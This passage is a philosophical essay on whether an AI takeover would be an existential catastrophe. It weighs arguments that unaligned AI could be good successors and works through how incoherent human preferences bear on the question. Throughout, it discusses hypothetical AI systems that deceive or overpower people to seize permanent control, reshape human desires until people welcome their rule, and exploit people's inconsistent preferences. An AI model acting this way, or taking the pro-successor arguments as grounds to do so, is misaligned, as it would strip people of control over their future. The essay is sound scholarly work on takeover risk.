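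By an impartial standard of value, disempowerment can be a catastrophe even if everyone on Earth lives comfortably, because of what the AI does with the rest of the universe. Suppose a million planets could each support a flourishing civilisation, and the AI leaves people one and fills the rest with machines that count sand. Nobody suffers, but 99.9999% of the possible value is lost. If the AI fills those planets with happy AI minds instead, little value is lost by the same standard.

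The probability of the sixth premise therefore depends on the standard for judging the outcome and on which takeovers are likely. Someone who judged by impartial value, and thought there was an even chance that the new rulers would create something about as good as people would have, might give the premise 50% instead of Carlsmith's 95%. With his other numbers unchanged, the total risk would fall from 5.1% to 2.7%. Even this large philosophical disagreement would leave a considerable risk of catastrophe.

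### Should people make way for better minds?

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that it would be good for humanity to arrange its own extinction. Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices such as cruelty.

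Shiller then started from the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when doing so would harm future generations far more than it helps us. On this principle, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for profit, even if the people who suffered would never have been born under a different policy. He could find no good reason to accept this principle and reject its counterpart, that we should greatly benefit future generations when we would have to give up comparatively little. Artificial people could have better lives than humans and might need fewer resources. If the land and energy that support one human life worth 60 units of well-being could support ten artificial lives worth 90 each, using them for the human would give up 840 units.

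Some people object that human imperfections give life its depth. Shiller replied that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial people whatever limitations would do them good. Others value humans for adding diversity to the world. Shiller thought artificial minds could be much more varied, and that a few humans could remain for diversity's sake.

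Shiller's proposal differs greatly from a takeover. He ruled out forcing it on people and didn't want anyone to commit suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans could live comfortably alongside their artificial successors. More importantly, he assumed that designers can choose what their creations are like, whereas Carlsmith's argument is about systems whose designers tried to do so and failed. One can accept everything Shiller says and still expect such systems to be terrible successors.

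Shiller challenges the view that human extinction would be a catastrophe in itself. He suggests three ways to resist his conclusion: deny that we could create artificial minds or know that we had, find something valuable in humans that nothing else could replace, or hold that we owe little to future generations. He points out that the first leaves the moral question open, because better science might remove the doubt.

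In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher appealed to people's own interests, arguing that creating artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This, too, is a reason to create successors deliberately, but it gives much less support to being overthrown by them.

#### Good successors among unaligned AI

Christiano considered the harder case of unaligned AI systems. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If an aligned AI leads to a future worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must lead to a future worth more than 90.

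Christiano thought some unaligned AI systems would probably pass. He considered a simulated world in which intelligent life evolves much as it did on Earth and develops its own civilisation. That civilisation would be alien to us, but he saw no strong reason to think its future would be worth less than ours. He was also moved by the golden rule: if we would want another civilisation to give us a chance in such a situation, perhaps we should give them one.

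But Christiano rejected the common intuition that we should be happy for whatever AI descendants we have. In a passage that Matthew Barnett quotes in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggested that people have this intuition because they compare AI to children. He thought it would be just as accurate to compare AI to corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

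Christiano also distinguished whether an AI's welfare matters from whether the world would be better if the AI got what it wanted. Compassionate people may confuse these two questions, but a conscious AI could deserve kindness and still make a dreadful ruler. The confusion could become dangerous if developers learn to make AI systems that are very good at seeming sympathetic. Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AI might recover 25% of the expected value lost by failing to align it, though he thought more reflection could move the figure to 0% or above 90%.

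#### Barnett's doubts about human values

Barnett is more sympathetic to unaligned AI. He expects its preferences to resemble human ones without matching them exactly, because developers train AI systems largely on human data. He also doubts that consciousness is rare, since octopuses and humans probably evolved it separately after diverging from a primitive flatworm. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might feel satisfaction at making them, and Barnett doesn't see why that would be worth less than a person's satisfaction at owning a luxury watch.

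He also doesn't think human control would do much for impartial value. Most people have no strong wish to fill the universe with happy beings, and when they deliberately breed conscious creatures in large numbers, it is usually for food.

In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett contrasted an AI takeover with an asteroid that wipes out all complex life. The asteroid would leave nobody to build a future, whereas AI systems might go on to build a civilisation across many galaxies. He compared an AI takeover to generational replacement, in which everyone who runs the world eventually dies and new people take over. He argued that treating the end of human control as uniquely catastrophic shows a bias in favour of our own species. He suggested that readers who insist an AI civilisation would be worse by "our lights" replace "human values" with "North American values" and see whether the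 argument still sounds fair.

Barnett agreed that the death of everyone now alive would be a disaster. For him, those deaths are the main reason human extinction would be bad, which makes extinction a much smaller disaster than Ord's definition suggests. He considered a policy that would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, the lower risk would save 80 million lives in expectation, while the delay would let billions die of old age. The policy makes sense only if the survival of the species, or the lives of people not yet born, matter a great deal.

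Some readers objected that Barnett was assuming, without evidence, that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one. He replied that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation could also turn out much better. But not knowing whether an outcome is better or worse doesn't make the two equally likely, and there is at least one reason to expect a difference. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argued that most of the value in the future would come from deliberate efforts to create it, and little from by-products of the economy. If 1% of resources went to such efforts and produced 1,000 times as much value per unit as the rest, that 1% would account for about 91% of all value. On this view, it hardly matters that most people aren't trying to fill the universe with good lives, as long as a few are. Some humans do have this aim, but we don't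 know whether an AI that seized power would.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes a more moderate point in favour of AI successors. People would probably disagree about some values however long they reflected, so human values cover a region of possibilities rather than a single point. Grace argued that if an AI's values fell within that region, its rule would be no worse in expectation than having other humans decide the long-run future. This is a good answer to the claim that any slight difference in values would be fatal. But the AI in Carlsmith's premises has already deceived or overpowered people to gain permanent control, which is some evidence that its values lie outside the region where most people's fall.

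### Values that drift anyway

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people who fear AI successors overlook how different their human descendants would be. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he wrote that the default future was "never going to be aligned". His reasons are that human cultures are very malleable, that they have changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy, and that this rate is likely to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have values we would find strange, and some of them may become more powerful than us within our lifetimes.

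Hanson sees AI systems as another kind of descendant. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argued that we should free them to adapt to new worlds and choose what they become. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he took their core argument to be that a mind's evolution or training reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances. Stated that way, the argument seems to apply to human descendants as well as to machines.

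In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith replied that Hanson's evidence could support the opposite conclusion. If human values would drift until our descendants created a world that we would find worthless even after we understood it fully, someone who cares about the future would still have reason to worry about AI. They would also have reason to worry about human descendants, and to try to influence what those descendants value.

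Hanson's readers may feel that it is presumptuous to fix later generations' values, since we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix ours. Carlsmith thought our gladness proves little, because if we accidentally created a civilisation devoted to maximising suffering, its members would also be glad that we hadn't interfered. He proposed asking instead whether the Greeks would approve of the change after reflection. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would see that it was wrong if someone explained why. In that case, stopping later generations from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning caused most past changes in values. Carlsmith still felt uneasy about trying to control what future people care about, and thought Hanson was right to point out the tension.

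The comparison with human descendants also leaves out the possibility that AI systems might kill existing people in a takeover, whereas children normally let their parents live. Hanson hoped that older minds would at least be allowed to retire and live off their investments, but he admitted that this was far from assured even if the newcomers were human. He also challenged readers to explain why AI systems would be more dangerous than strange human descendants. Carlsmith answered that laws and social pressure may not protect people once AI systems hold most of the hard power.

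Barnett made a comparison related to Hanson's in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he wrote that he would be happy to give unaligned AI systems some control over the future, just as he would give some to human children who didn't share all his values. The word "some" is important. A couple whose daughter rejects their religion have usually spent twenty years teaching her, arguing with her and perhaps learning from her. They took part in the change, although they didn't control how it turned out, and they can go on practising their religion after she leaves it. If she locked them in the house and burned their books, they would have a complaint whether or not her beliefs were better than theirs.

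People can take part in a change that nobody planned, as they did when farming replaced hunting and gathering. But many historical changes were imposed on people by conquest or forced conversion. These changes most resemble a takeover, and few people now defend them by arguing that values would have drifted anyway.

### Objections from population ethics

Population ethics is the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. Thorstad, who criticizes other premises, noted that several positions in this field would let someone deny that a future without humanity is catastrophic.

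According to one of them, associated with the philosopher Jan Narveson, it is good to make people happy but not to create additional happy people. Suppose a takeover kills the 8 billion people now alive and prevents a trillion good future lives. If every life counts equally, the future lives make up more than 99% of the loss, but someone who agrees with Narveson counts only the 8 billion. She might therefore reject the sixth premise, denying that the value of the long-term future has fallen drastically, and still regard the takeover as the worst mass killing in history. Her reason for wanting to prevent it would be much like Barnett's.

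On another view, future people might suffer so much that it would be better if they never existed. Thorstad cites David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm. These views would make extinction less bad, but they give no general reason to welcome AI rule, because an AI that didn't care about suffering might create vast numbers of suffering minds if they were useful to it.

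Thorstad also mentions that posthuman successors could be wiser and more numerous than we are. Like Shiller's argument, this one depends on what the successors are like. A billion wise minds might be a great improvement, but the argument from power-seeking gives no reason to expect that whatever takes power will be wise.

### Keeping options open

People who disagree about all of this can still agree that it is too early to decide. Christiano argued that even if we could build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, we should strongly prefer an aligned one, because it would give us more time to think before doing anything irreversible. Carlsmith's hope that people will choose "wisely" among different paths reflects much the same idea.

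A simple calculation shows why waiting can be valuable. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a future run by AI successors would be worth 100 and a 40% chance that it would be worth nothing. A future run by people would be worth 50. Handing over control now has an expected value of 60, which is better than keeping control for good. But if people can first find out what the successors would be like, they will hand over control in the good case and keep it in the bad one:

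0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80

Waiting adds 20 to the expected value, even for someone who already favours the successors. An unintended takeover removes the option to wait, which is a reason to call it a serious loss before knowing whether the new rulers will be good.

The advantage of waiting depends on what happens in the meantime. If there is a chance *r* that people will destroy themselves while thinking, waiting is worth 80 × (1 − *r*), which is less than 60 once *r* is above 25%. Waiting is also worth less if people would learn little, or would learn the truth and then ignore it because they liked being in charge. Ord's own description of a species whose wisdom has lagged behind its power gives some reason to worry about both.

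AI systems might also become better than people at moral reasoning. Forethought published an essay on whether the best future is one in which people hand important moral decisions to AI. It discusses the danger that this would help someone seize power or fix one set of values permanently. Both dangers are smaller if people can take the decisions back, so one can favour asking AI for moral guidance and still oppose giving it permanent control.

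The argument from options also limits what people may do with their own power. A government that made human rule over AI permanent would prevent later generations from sharing power with minds that deserved it, just as an AI takeover would prevent them from refusing to share it. The argument also assumes that people could come to understand the choice better, so that their later decision would be better than one made now. This is a modest assumption if they need to learn whether a particular AI is conscious or keeps its promises. It is more demanding if they must also learn what they ought to value, which may be impossible if their values are radically incoherent.

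## Whether the argument survives radical incoherence in human values

Incoherence in human values could undermine Carlsmith's sixth premise, that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe. How much it does so depends on how incoherent those values are. It hardly affects the prediction that a takeover will happen.

### Gaps in preferences

Economists have a standard way to represent a person who can't rank all her options: they use a set of utility functions, each of which is, roughly, one way to complete her ranking. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that doesn't assume completeness, the condition that any two options are comparable. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of their conditions, since it is false of real people and hard to accept even as an ideal. Dubra,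 Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that a set of utility functions can represent preferences that meet the other standard conditions.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the rule exactly. If *U* is the set of functions, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that option *p* leads to outcome *x*, then:

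*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σ *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*) for every *u* in *U*

So one option ranks above another only if no completion ranks it lower. Suppose a woman is torn between three futures for humanity: quiet villages (A), cities in space (B) and a long age of scholarship (C). In a fourth future (D), machines count sand and there are no people. The table gives the value of each future on three completions of her preferences, and on a fourth completion discussed later. The last column gives the value of being free to choose among A, B and C, if she chooses whichever the completion ranks highest.

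| Completion | A | B | C | D | Free choice of A, B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the first three completions, a takeover that imposes D reduces the value from 1 to 0. She can conclude that the takeover is worse without knowing which completion is really hers, or even believing that one of them is. The takeover is still worse if she mixes the completions. If she gives them weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, free choice is worth 0.5 and D is worth 0.

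A takeover that imposes A is worse than free choice on the second and third completions and equally good on the first, so free choice still ranks higher. This result is less secure, however, because if she can't rank the three futures, she might draw lots, and her freedom would then be worth only 1/3 on each completion. Imposing D would still be worse than free choice on all three, but imposing A would now be better on the first and worse on the others, so the rule would not rank either above the other. Gaps in people's preferences therefore make it harder to condemn an AI that imposes one of the futures they can't rank than one that imposes a future they would never choose.

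The fourth completion covers the possibility that part of her thinks the universe would be better off without people. On that completion, D is worth 1 and her freedom is worth nothing, so the completions no longer agree about any of these takeovers. She could give the fourth completion a low weight, but the rule doesn't require it.

Perhaps few individuals are torn in this way, but among eight billion people some certainly want humanity to die out. Danan and colleagues extended the analysis to groups, showing that if society's preferences include every preference that all its members share, then, given a technical condition, each of society's utility functions is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Society may still have many such functions because the weights aren't settled. Suppose 999 people value freedom at 1 and D at 0, and one person has the opposite values. Freedom ranks above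 D under any weights that give the dissenter less than half the total. If people accept a modest principle of fairness, they can therefore agree that this takeover is bad even if they disagree widely about how to weigh one another's interests and don't rank every future.

### Catastrophes for one goal and for nearly every goal

Alex Turner, who led the work on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, reached a similar comparison differently, by distinguishing events that ruin a particular goal from events that ruin nearly every goal. Tying a shoelace would be a catastrophe for an agent that cared only about living in a universe where nobody had ever tied one. An asteroid strike is a catastrophe for people, trout, and almost anything else with goals on Earth. Turner thought most human catastrophes were the second kind. He argued that people can usually create something valuable again as long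 as they still have time, energy and control, so human values are less fragile in practice than Yudkowsky's essay suggests.

A takeover fits only partly into this scheme, because it greatly improves the AI's own prospects. A commenter pointed out that an AI trained to avoid catastrophes for every agent would still have a reason to remove humans from power. The comparison has to be about goals that people might pursue.

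Turner made such a comparison with what he called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on leaves a person at least as able to achieve each of them as leaving it off. In his example, a person can have either doughnuts or dogs without the AI. If she switches it on, it gives her pancakes, which she couldn't have got on her own. She gains if she wanted pancakes most and loses otherwise. Turner added that even an AI with a perfect copy of human values would obstruct most other goals if it ruled as a dictator.

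Turner assumed that the person has a definite goal that nobody knows. Considering many goals protects her against a mistake about which one it is. An incoherent person has no such hidden goal, and Turner acknowledged that his definition might not make sense without one. Coherent completions of her values can take the place of the unknown goal, but only if there is a limit on which completions count and a fact about what she would do under each one.

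### Cycles

No completion can preserve every preference in a cycle. The woman described earlier prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A, and she pays for each swap until she is back where she started. Philosophers call this a money pump. If she starts in C with £1,000 and pays £10 per swap, three swaps leave her in C with £970. If a trader repeats the three offers another 32 times, she will have £10 left.

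It seems obvious that she has lost something, but her own preferences make this harder to state than it looks. At each step she moved to a combination of flat and money that she preferred:

C with £1,000 → B with £990 → A with £980 → C with £970

Her preferences aren't transitive, so preferring each position to the one before doesn't make the last position the best. When she compares the first and last directly, she prefers the first, because the last is the same flat with £30 less. We can also remove the cycle by dropping any one of her three preferences between flats, which leaves the ranking A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. On each ranking she would rather live in C with £1,000 than with £970, so she has lost by all three rankings.

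The same method works for a takeover. If an AI demolishes all three buildings to make room for a data centre, she is worse off on every repair, provided she prefers each flat to having no home. A person can have cyclic preferences among good outcomes and still rank them all above a terrible one.

The verdict is less secure when the terrible outcome is itself part of the cycle. The philosopher Warren Quinn described such a case in 1990. A man wears a device that causes pain and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never move down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the money. In the end he is in such agony that he would give back his whole fortune to return to 0.

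People could give up control in much the same way. Each time an institution hands a task to AI, it might save money and lose too little influence for anyone to notice. After a thousand such transfers, people might have almost no influence and wish they had never begun, even though they welcomed each one.

Quinn's cycle contains 1,001 preferences, one for each step and one for 0 over 1,000. If we repair it by dropping a single preference, 1,000 of the 1,001 possible repairs still rank 0 above 1,000. The other drops the preference for 0 over 1,000 and ranks 1,000, agony with a fortune, highest. To reject that repair, we need a reason that goes beyond the man's preferences. A plausible one is that he can easily tell 0 from 1,000 but can't feel any difference at the individual steps. This reason concerns how well he can judge the options rather than what he ought to value.

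### When more options make people worse off

The woman in the money pump would have kept her £1,000 if nobody had offered her a swap, so having more options left her worse off. The earlier table assumed that free choice is worth as much as the best future available, which is true only for someone who chooses well.

Suppose instead that people left to themselves have a 90% chance of destroying civilisation and ending up in D, with the remaining 10% divided equally among A, B and C. Their freedom is then worth 1/30 on each of the first three completions. If an AI took over and chose at random among A, B and C, the takeover would be worth 1/3 on each, ten times as much as their freedom. Turner conceded something related when he wrote that giving people power tends to be good unless they are more anti-rational than rational.

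This is a gap in any argument from lost power to lost value, and it can arise even when people's values are coherent. Carlsmith's argument is less vulnerable to it than the example suggests, because the AI in his premises has pursued power in ways its designers didn't intend, and that history gives no reason to expect it to choose at random among the futures people care about. Defenders of the sixth premise must still claim that people would usually make better use of control than such an AI would, which is a claim about human conduct as well as human values.

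In everyday life, people with incoherent preferences rarely need a guardian to protect them from money pumps. Few traders know a stranger's preferences well enough to design a pump, and the person being exploited can refuse the next swap once they notice what is happening. Some writers make a similar argument about machines, expecting optimisation to turn any advanced agent into a maximiser of expected utility because other agents suffer sure losses. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney is sceptical of this. But unlike a human trader, an AI that wanted people's resources and understood their preferences in detail could find and exploit even obscure inconsistencies. People with incoherent values may therefore have more to fear from a powerful AI than consistent people do.

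### Preferences that an AI can change

An AI that rules people could also change what they want until they no longer object. The sociologist Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that shaping people's desires may be the most effective form of power, because it prevents complaints from arising. He distinguished this power from harmless influence by appealing to people's real interests, roughly what they would want if they could choose independently of whoever holds power over them. If human values are radically incoherent, there may be no answer to what they would want, and it becomes hard to say why a contented population has been wronged.

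*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. The model resembles the Markov decision processes in the power-seeking theorems, except that the reward function represents a person's current preferences and the AI's actions can change it. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, but watching one makes him a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The first video scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones, so his total is zero after two videos and positive from the third onward. An AI that maximises this total will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

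Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. They also noticed that influence can seem unwelcome in one story and welcome in another with the same scores. Suppose Bob dislikes opera and comes to love it after a dull first evening. Most people would call this an education, even though the scores could be the same as in the unwelcome case, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which preferences should have authority.

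The table compares eight ways to choose by applying them to a case where an AI takes over and then slowly teaches people to love its rule, assuming they would otherwise have kept wanting to govern themselves.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Verdict on the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those people have at each moment | Bad at first, but good overall if contentment lasts long enough |
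| Final | Those people have at the end | Good |
| Initial | Those people have at the start | Bad |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have had without the AI | Bad |
| Constrained real-time | Those people have at each moment, but the AI may not change how they develop | Forbidden |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Bad at the start, but good once people have changed |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the choice |
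| Unambiguous desirability | All those people could come to have | Forbidden, since today's preferences oppose it |

Counting only people's initial preferences, which seems the natural defence against a manipulative AI, holds people to their present views and can also lead an AI to change people for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI encourages him until he becomes one, but he hates it and is miserable from then on. The AI still has good reason to keep him a poet, because it counts only his original preferences.

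The last objective in the table is closest to the unanimity rule for completions. It lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues admit that their rule may often be this restrictive, and suggest that when nothing else passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

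Requiring unanimity protects people much more when it is a condition for giving an AI permission than when it is a condition for calling a takeover bad. Today's preferences are enough to deny the AI permission. But once the AI can produce people who love its rule, the takeover is an improvement under some set of preferences, so the verdict that it is bad is no longer unanimous. The AI has in effect added the fourth completion to the table. An observer who still wants to condemn the takeover must find a reason to discount the preferences the AI created.

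The obvious reason is that the AI caused them, but something outside a person causes most of her preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people form preferences through their tools, their companions and even the questions researchers ask them, and that inequalities of power shape what people want from work and how readily they stand up for themselves. Freezing people's current preferences would be a poor solution because, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, it could keep them from the experiences through which their values would otherwise develop.

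A better approach is to judge how the change happened. Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, endorsed on reflection, and based on accurate knowledge, and that limit manipulation and leave people with power when the future is uncertain. Radically incoherent people couldn't meet the first two requirements, but the other three don't depend on a consistent ranking. According to Turner, an AI has probably manipulated a shopper if she asks it for advice and ends up with blue shoes whatever she wanted at first. An observer could test for this with many different shoppers without deciding which shoes anyone ought to like.

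*Who's in Charge?* uses both kinds of standard. It treats a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Only the first standard still fully applies if the radical view is right. If an assistant persuades her that an ancient forest is worthless scrubland, it has misled her whatever she values. False belief was also the most common form of severe risk in the study's 1.5 million conversations with Claude, though that risk appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

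Users gave higher approval than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment, but some people who had sent messages the AI wrote later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their approval at the time and their later regret are both real preferences. We can give the regret more authority only if some of a person's judgements represent her better than others, and on the radical view none do.

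### When any completion is as good as another

On the radical view, no completion is better justified than any other, so there is no principled reason to exclude any from the set *U*. Some completion ranks D highest, so we can't use the rule of unanimity to condemn a takeover that imposes D.

Turner gave an extreme example of how easy completions are to construct. In an interview on AXRP, he said that people may not be well described as maximising any objective, except in a trivial sense. One can always define a function that assigns 1 to whatever actually happens and 0 to everything else. Humanity has always done perfectly by that function, and would still do perfectly if an AI killed everyone tomorrow.

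Counting completions doesn't restore the verdict, because the result depends on how we divide up the futures. A, B or C comes first in 18 of the 24 ways to rank A, B, C and D without ties, so free choice is better than an imposed D in three-quarters of the rankings. If we treat A, B and C as a single future in which people are in charge, the share drops to half. If we divide them into 99 futures, it rises to 99%. The same problem made it hard to turn the power-seeking theorems into probabilities.

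A narrower verdict does survive. Suppose people can have A, B or C, and a takeover leaves them with only A. Having only A is no better than having all three options under any completion, as long as people would act on whichever completion they had. Oddly, an imposed A is now easier to condemn than an imposed D, the reverse of the original case with three completions. But this comparison shows only that nobody gains. It can't establish whether anyone loses much, which matters because a catastrophe has to be a large loss.

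#### Options without a final answer

One reason to keep options open is that people may later learn what they want. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) used this idea to design cautious agents. A factory robot with a badly chosen goal might break expensive equipment before its designers could correct it. Turner therefore penalised agents for changing their ability to pursue other goals. This produced cautious but effective behaviour even when he generated the other goals at random. He hoped that an agent still able to pursue random goals would also be able to pursue the right one.

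If reflection will eventually endorse one of the first three completions, and each is equally likely, choosing a future now has an expected value of 1/3 and waiting has a value of 1. If human values are so incoherent that reflection will never settle anything, people who wait must draw lots later instead of now, and they gain nothing by the delay.

Another reason to keep options is that different people can use them differently. If a third of humanity acts on each completion and the three futures can exist side by side, everyone can have what they want, whereas imposing A satisfies only a third. Options also let people respond to what happens to them. Someone in a room filling with smoke can use a door that opens even if she could never form a theory of the good life. Both reasons hold even if reflection doesn't converge, but only if it matters whether people get what they want or escape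 what hurts them.

### Interests without consistent preferences

Being burned would be bad for a newborn baby or a dog, even though neither has a ranking of possible futures. This suggests that people could have interests even if their preferences were radically incoherent. Two of the standards for judging a takeover, human welfare and impartial value, can still apply in that case, because neither requires people's preferences to be consistent with one another.

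The comparison is persuasive about pain, but it proves less than it seems to. Babies and dogs may have few preferences, but they very reliably try to avoid pain, so they are simple rather than incoherent. A critic could say that their interest in avoiding pain comes from this one steady preference, and that an adult who sought and avoided the same pain for no reason would have no such interest. But real adults aren't like that. A marathon runner accepts pain to finish the race, and few people are indifferent to agony that achieves nothing. Even if human values are incoherent about careers, politics and the distant future, that doesn't show they are incoherent about pain.

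Death is a harder case because a baby has no idea of its own future, so it can't want to go on living in the way an adult can. The usual explanation of why death is bad for a baby is that it deprives the baby of the good things its life would have contained. That explanation needs some view about which things are good, such as play, affection or freedom from pain, but the view needn't be complete. We can be sure that a healthy child's next fifty years would contain more good than bad without being able to say whether she should become a lawyer or a musician.

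Interests of this kind are enough to condemn a takeover that kills or tortures people, but they offer much less support for the idea that people need to be in charge. A well-kept dog makes no important decisions about its own life, and most owners think it can live well. If the comparison with animals were the only basis for human interests, an AI that kept people safe, healthy and entertained might take nothing from them that mattered. Anyone who objected would again have to claim that self-government is good for people, though not for dogs. Adults can make plans, resent being overruled and hold one another to account, all without consistent preferences. But the claim that these abilities make self-government good for them is a value judgment, and the reliable human aversion to pain doesn't establish it.

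### If there are no human interests at all

The most extreme position is that nothing is good or bad for anyone, so pain doesn't make a life worse and death is no loss to the person who dies. Someone who holds this view can still accept the prediction of a takeover but must reject the sixth premise.

If early death isn't bad for people, curing cancer does them no good, and neither does making them richer. A critic who rejects the power-seeking argument on these grounds therefore loses every reason to want the benefits of AI, and can't complain that safety measures would delay a cure for ageing.

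The AI researcher Jessica Taylor made a similar point about alignment. If humans don't really have values, she wrote, then we don't really value alignment either, so we can't be seriously trying to achieve it, and someone would have to rethink which problem is worth solving. Her point applies to people who have no values, not to people whose values conflict. Taylor went on to assume that the human brain contains one or more approximate utility maximisers, which allows for considerable conflict. People with conflicting values can still seriously try to achieve something, as a couple does when raising children despite disagreeing with each other, and sometimes with themselves, about how to do it.

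None of this proves the extreme position false. A person could consistently hold that neither a takeover nor a cure for cancer matters. The objection undermines itself only when she offers it as advice, because it gives her no more reason to build AI quickly than to build it slowly or not at all.

Few people are completely certain of such a view, and even a little doubt makes a difference. The philosopher Jacob Ross argued in 2006 that theories on which nothing matters can be set aside when deciding what to do, since they never favour one choice over another. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that there are no human interests. If there are, a takeover would be a loss of 100, and a safety measure would reduce its probability by five percentage points at a cost of 1 in delayed benefits. The measure's expected value is:

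0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (0.05 × 100 − 1) = 0.4

If she becomes 99% sure, the result falls to 0.04, which is still positive, so her doubts reduce the stakes without changing which choice is better. She still has to decide how bad a takeover would be if people do have interests, and that requires one of the standards her scepticism was meant to avoid.
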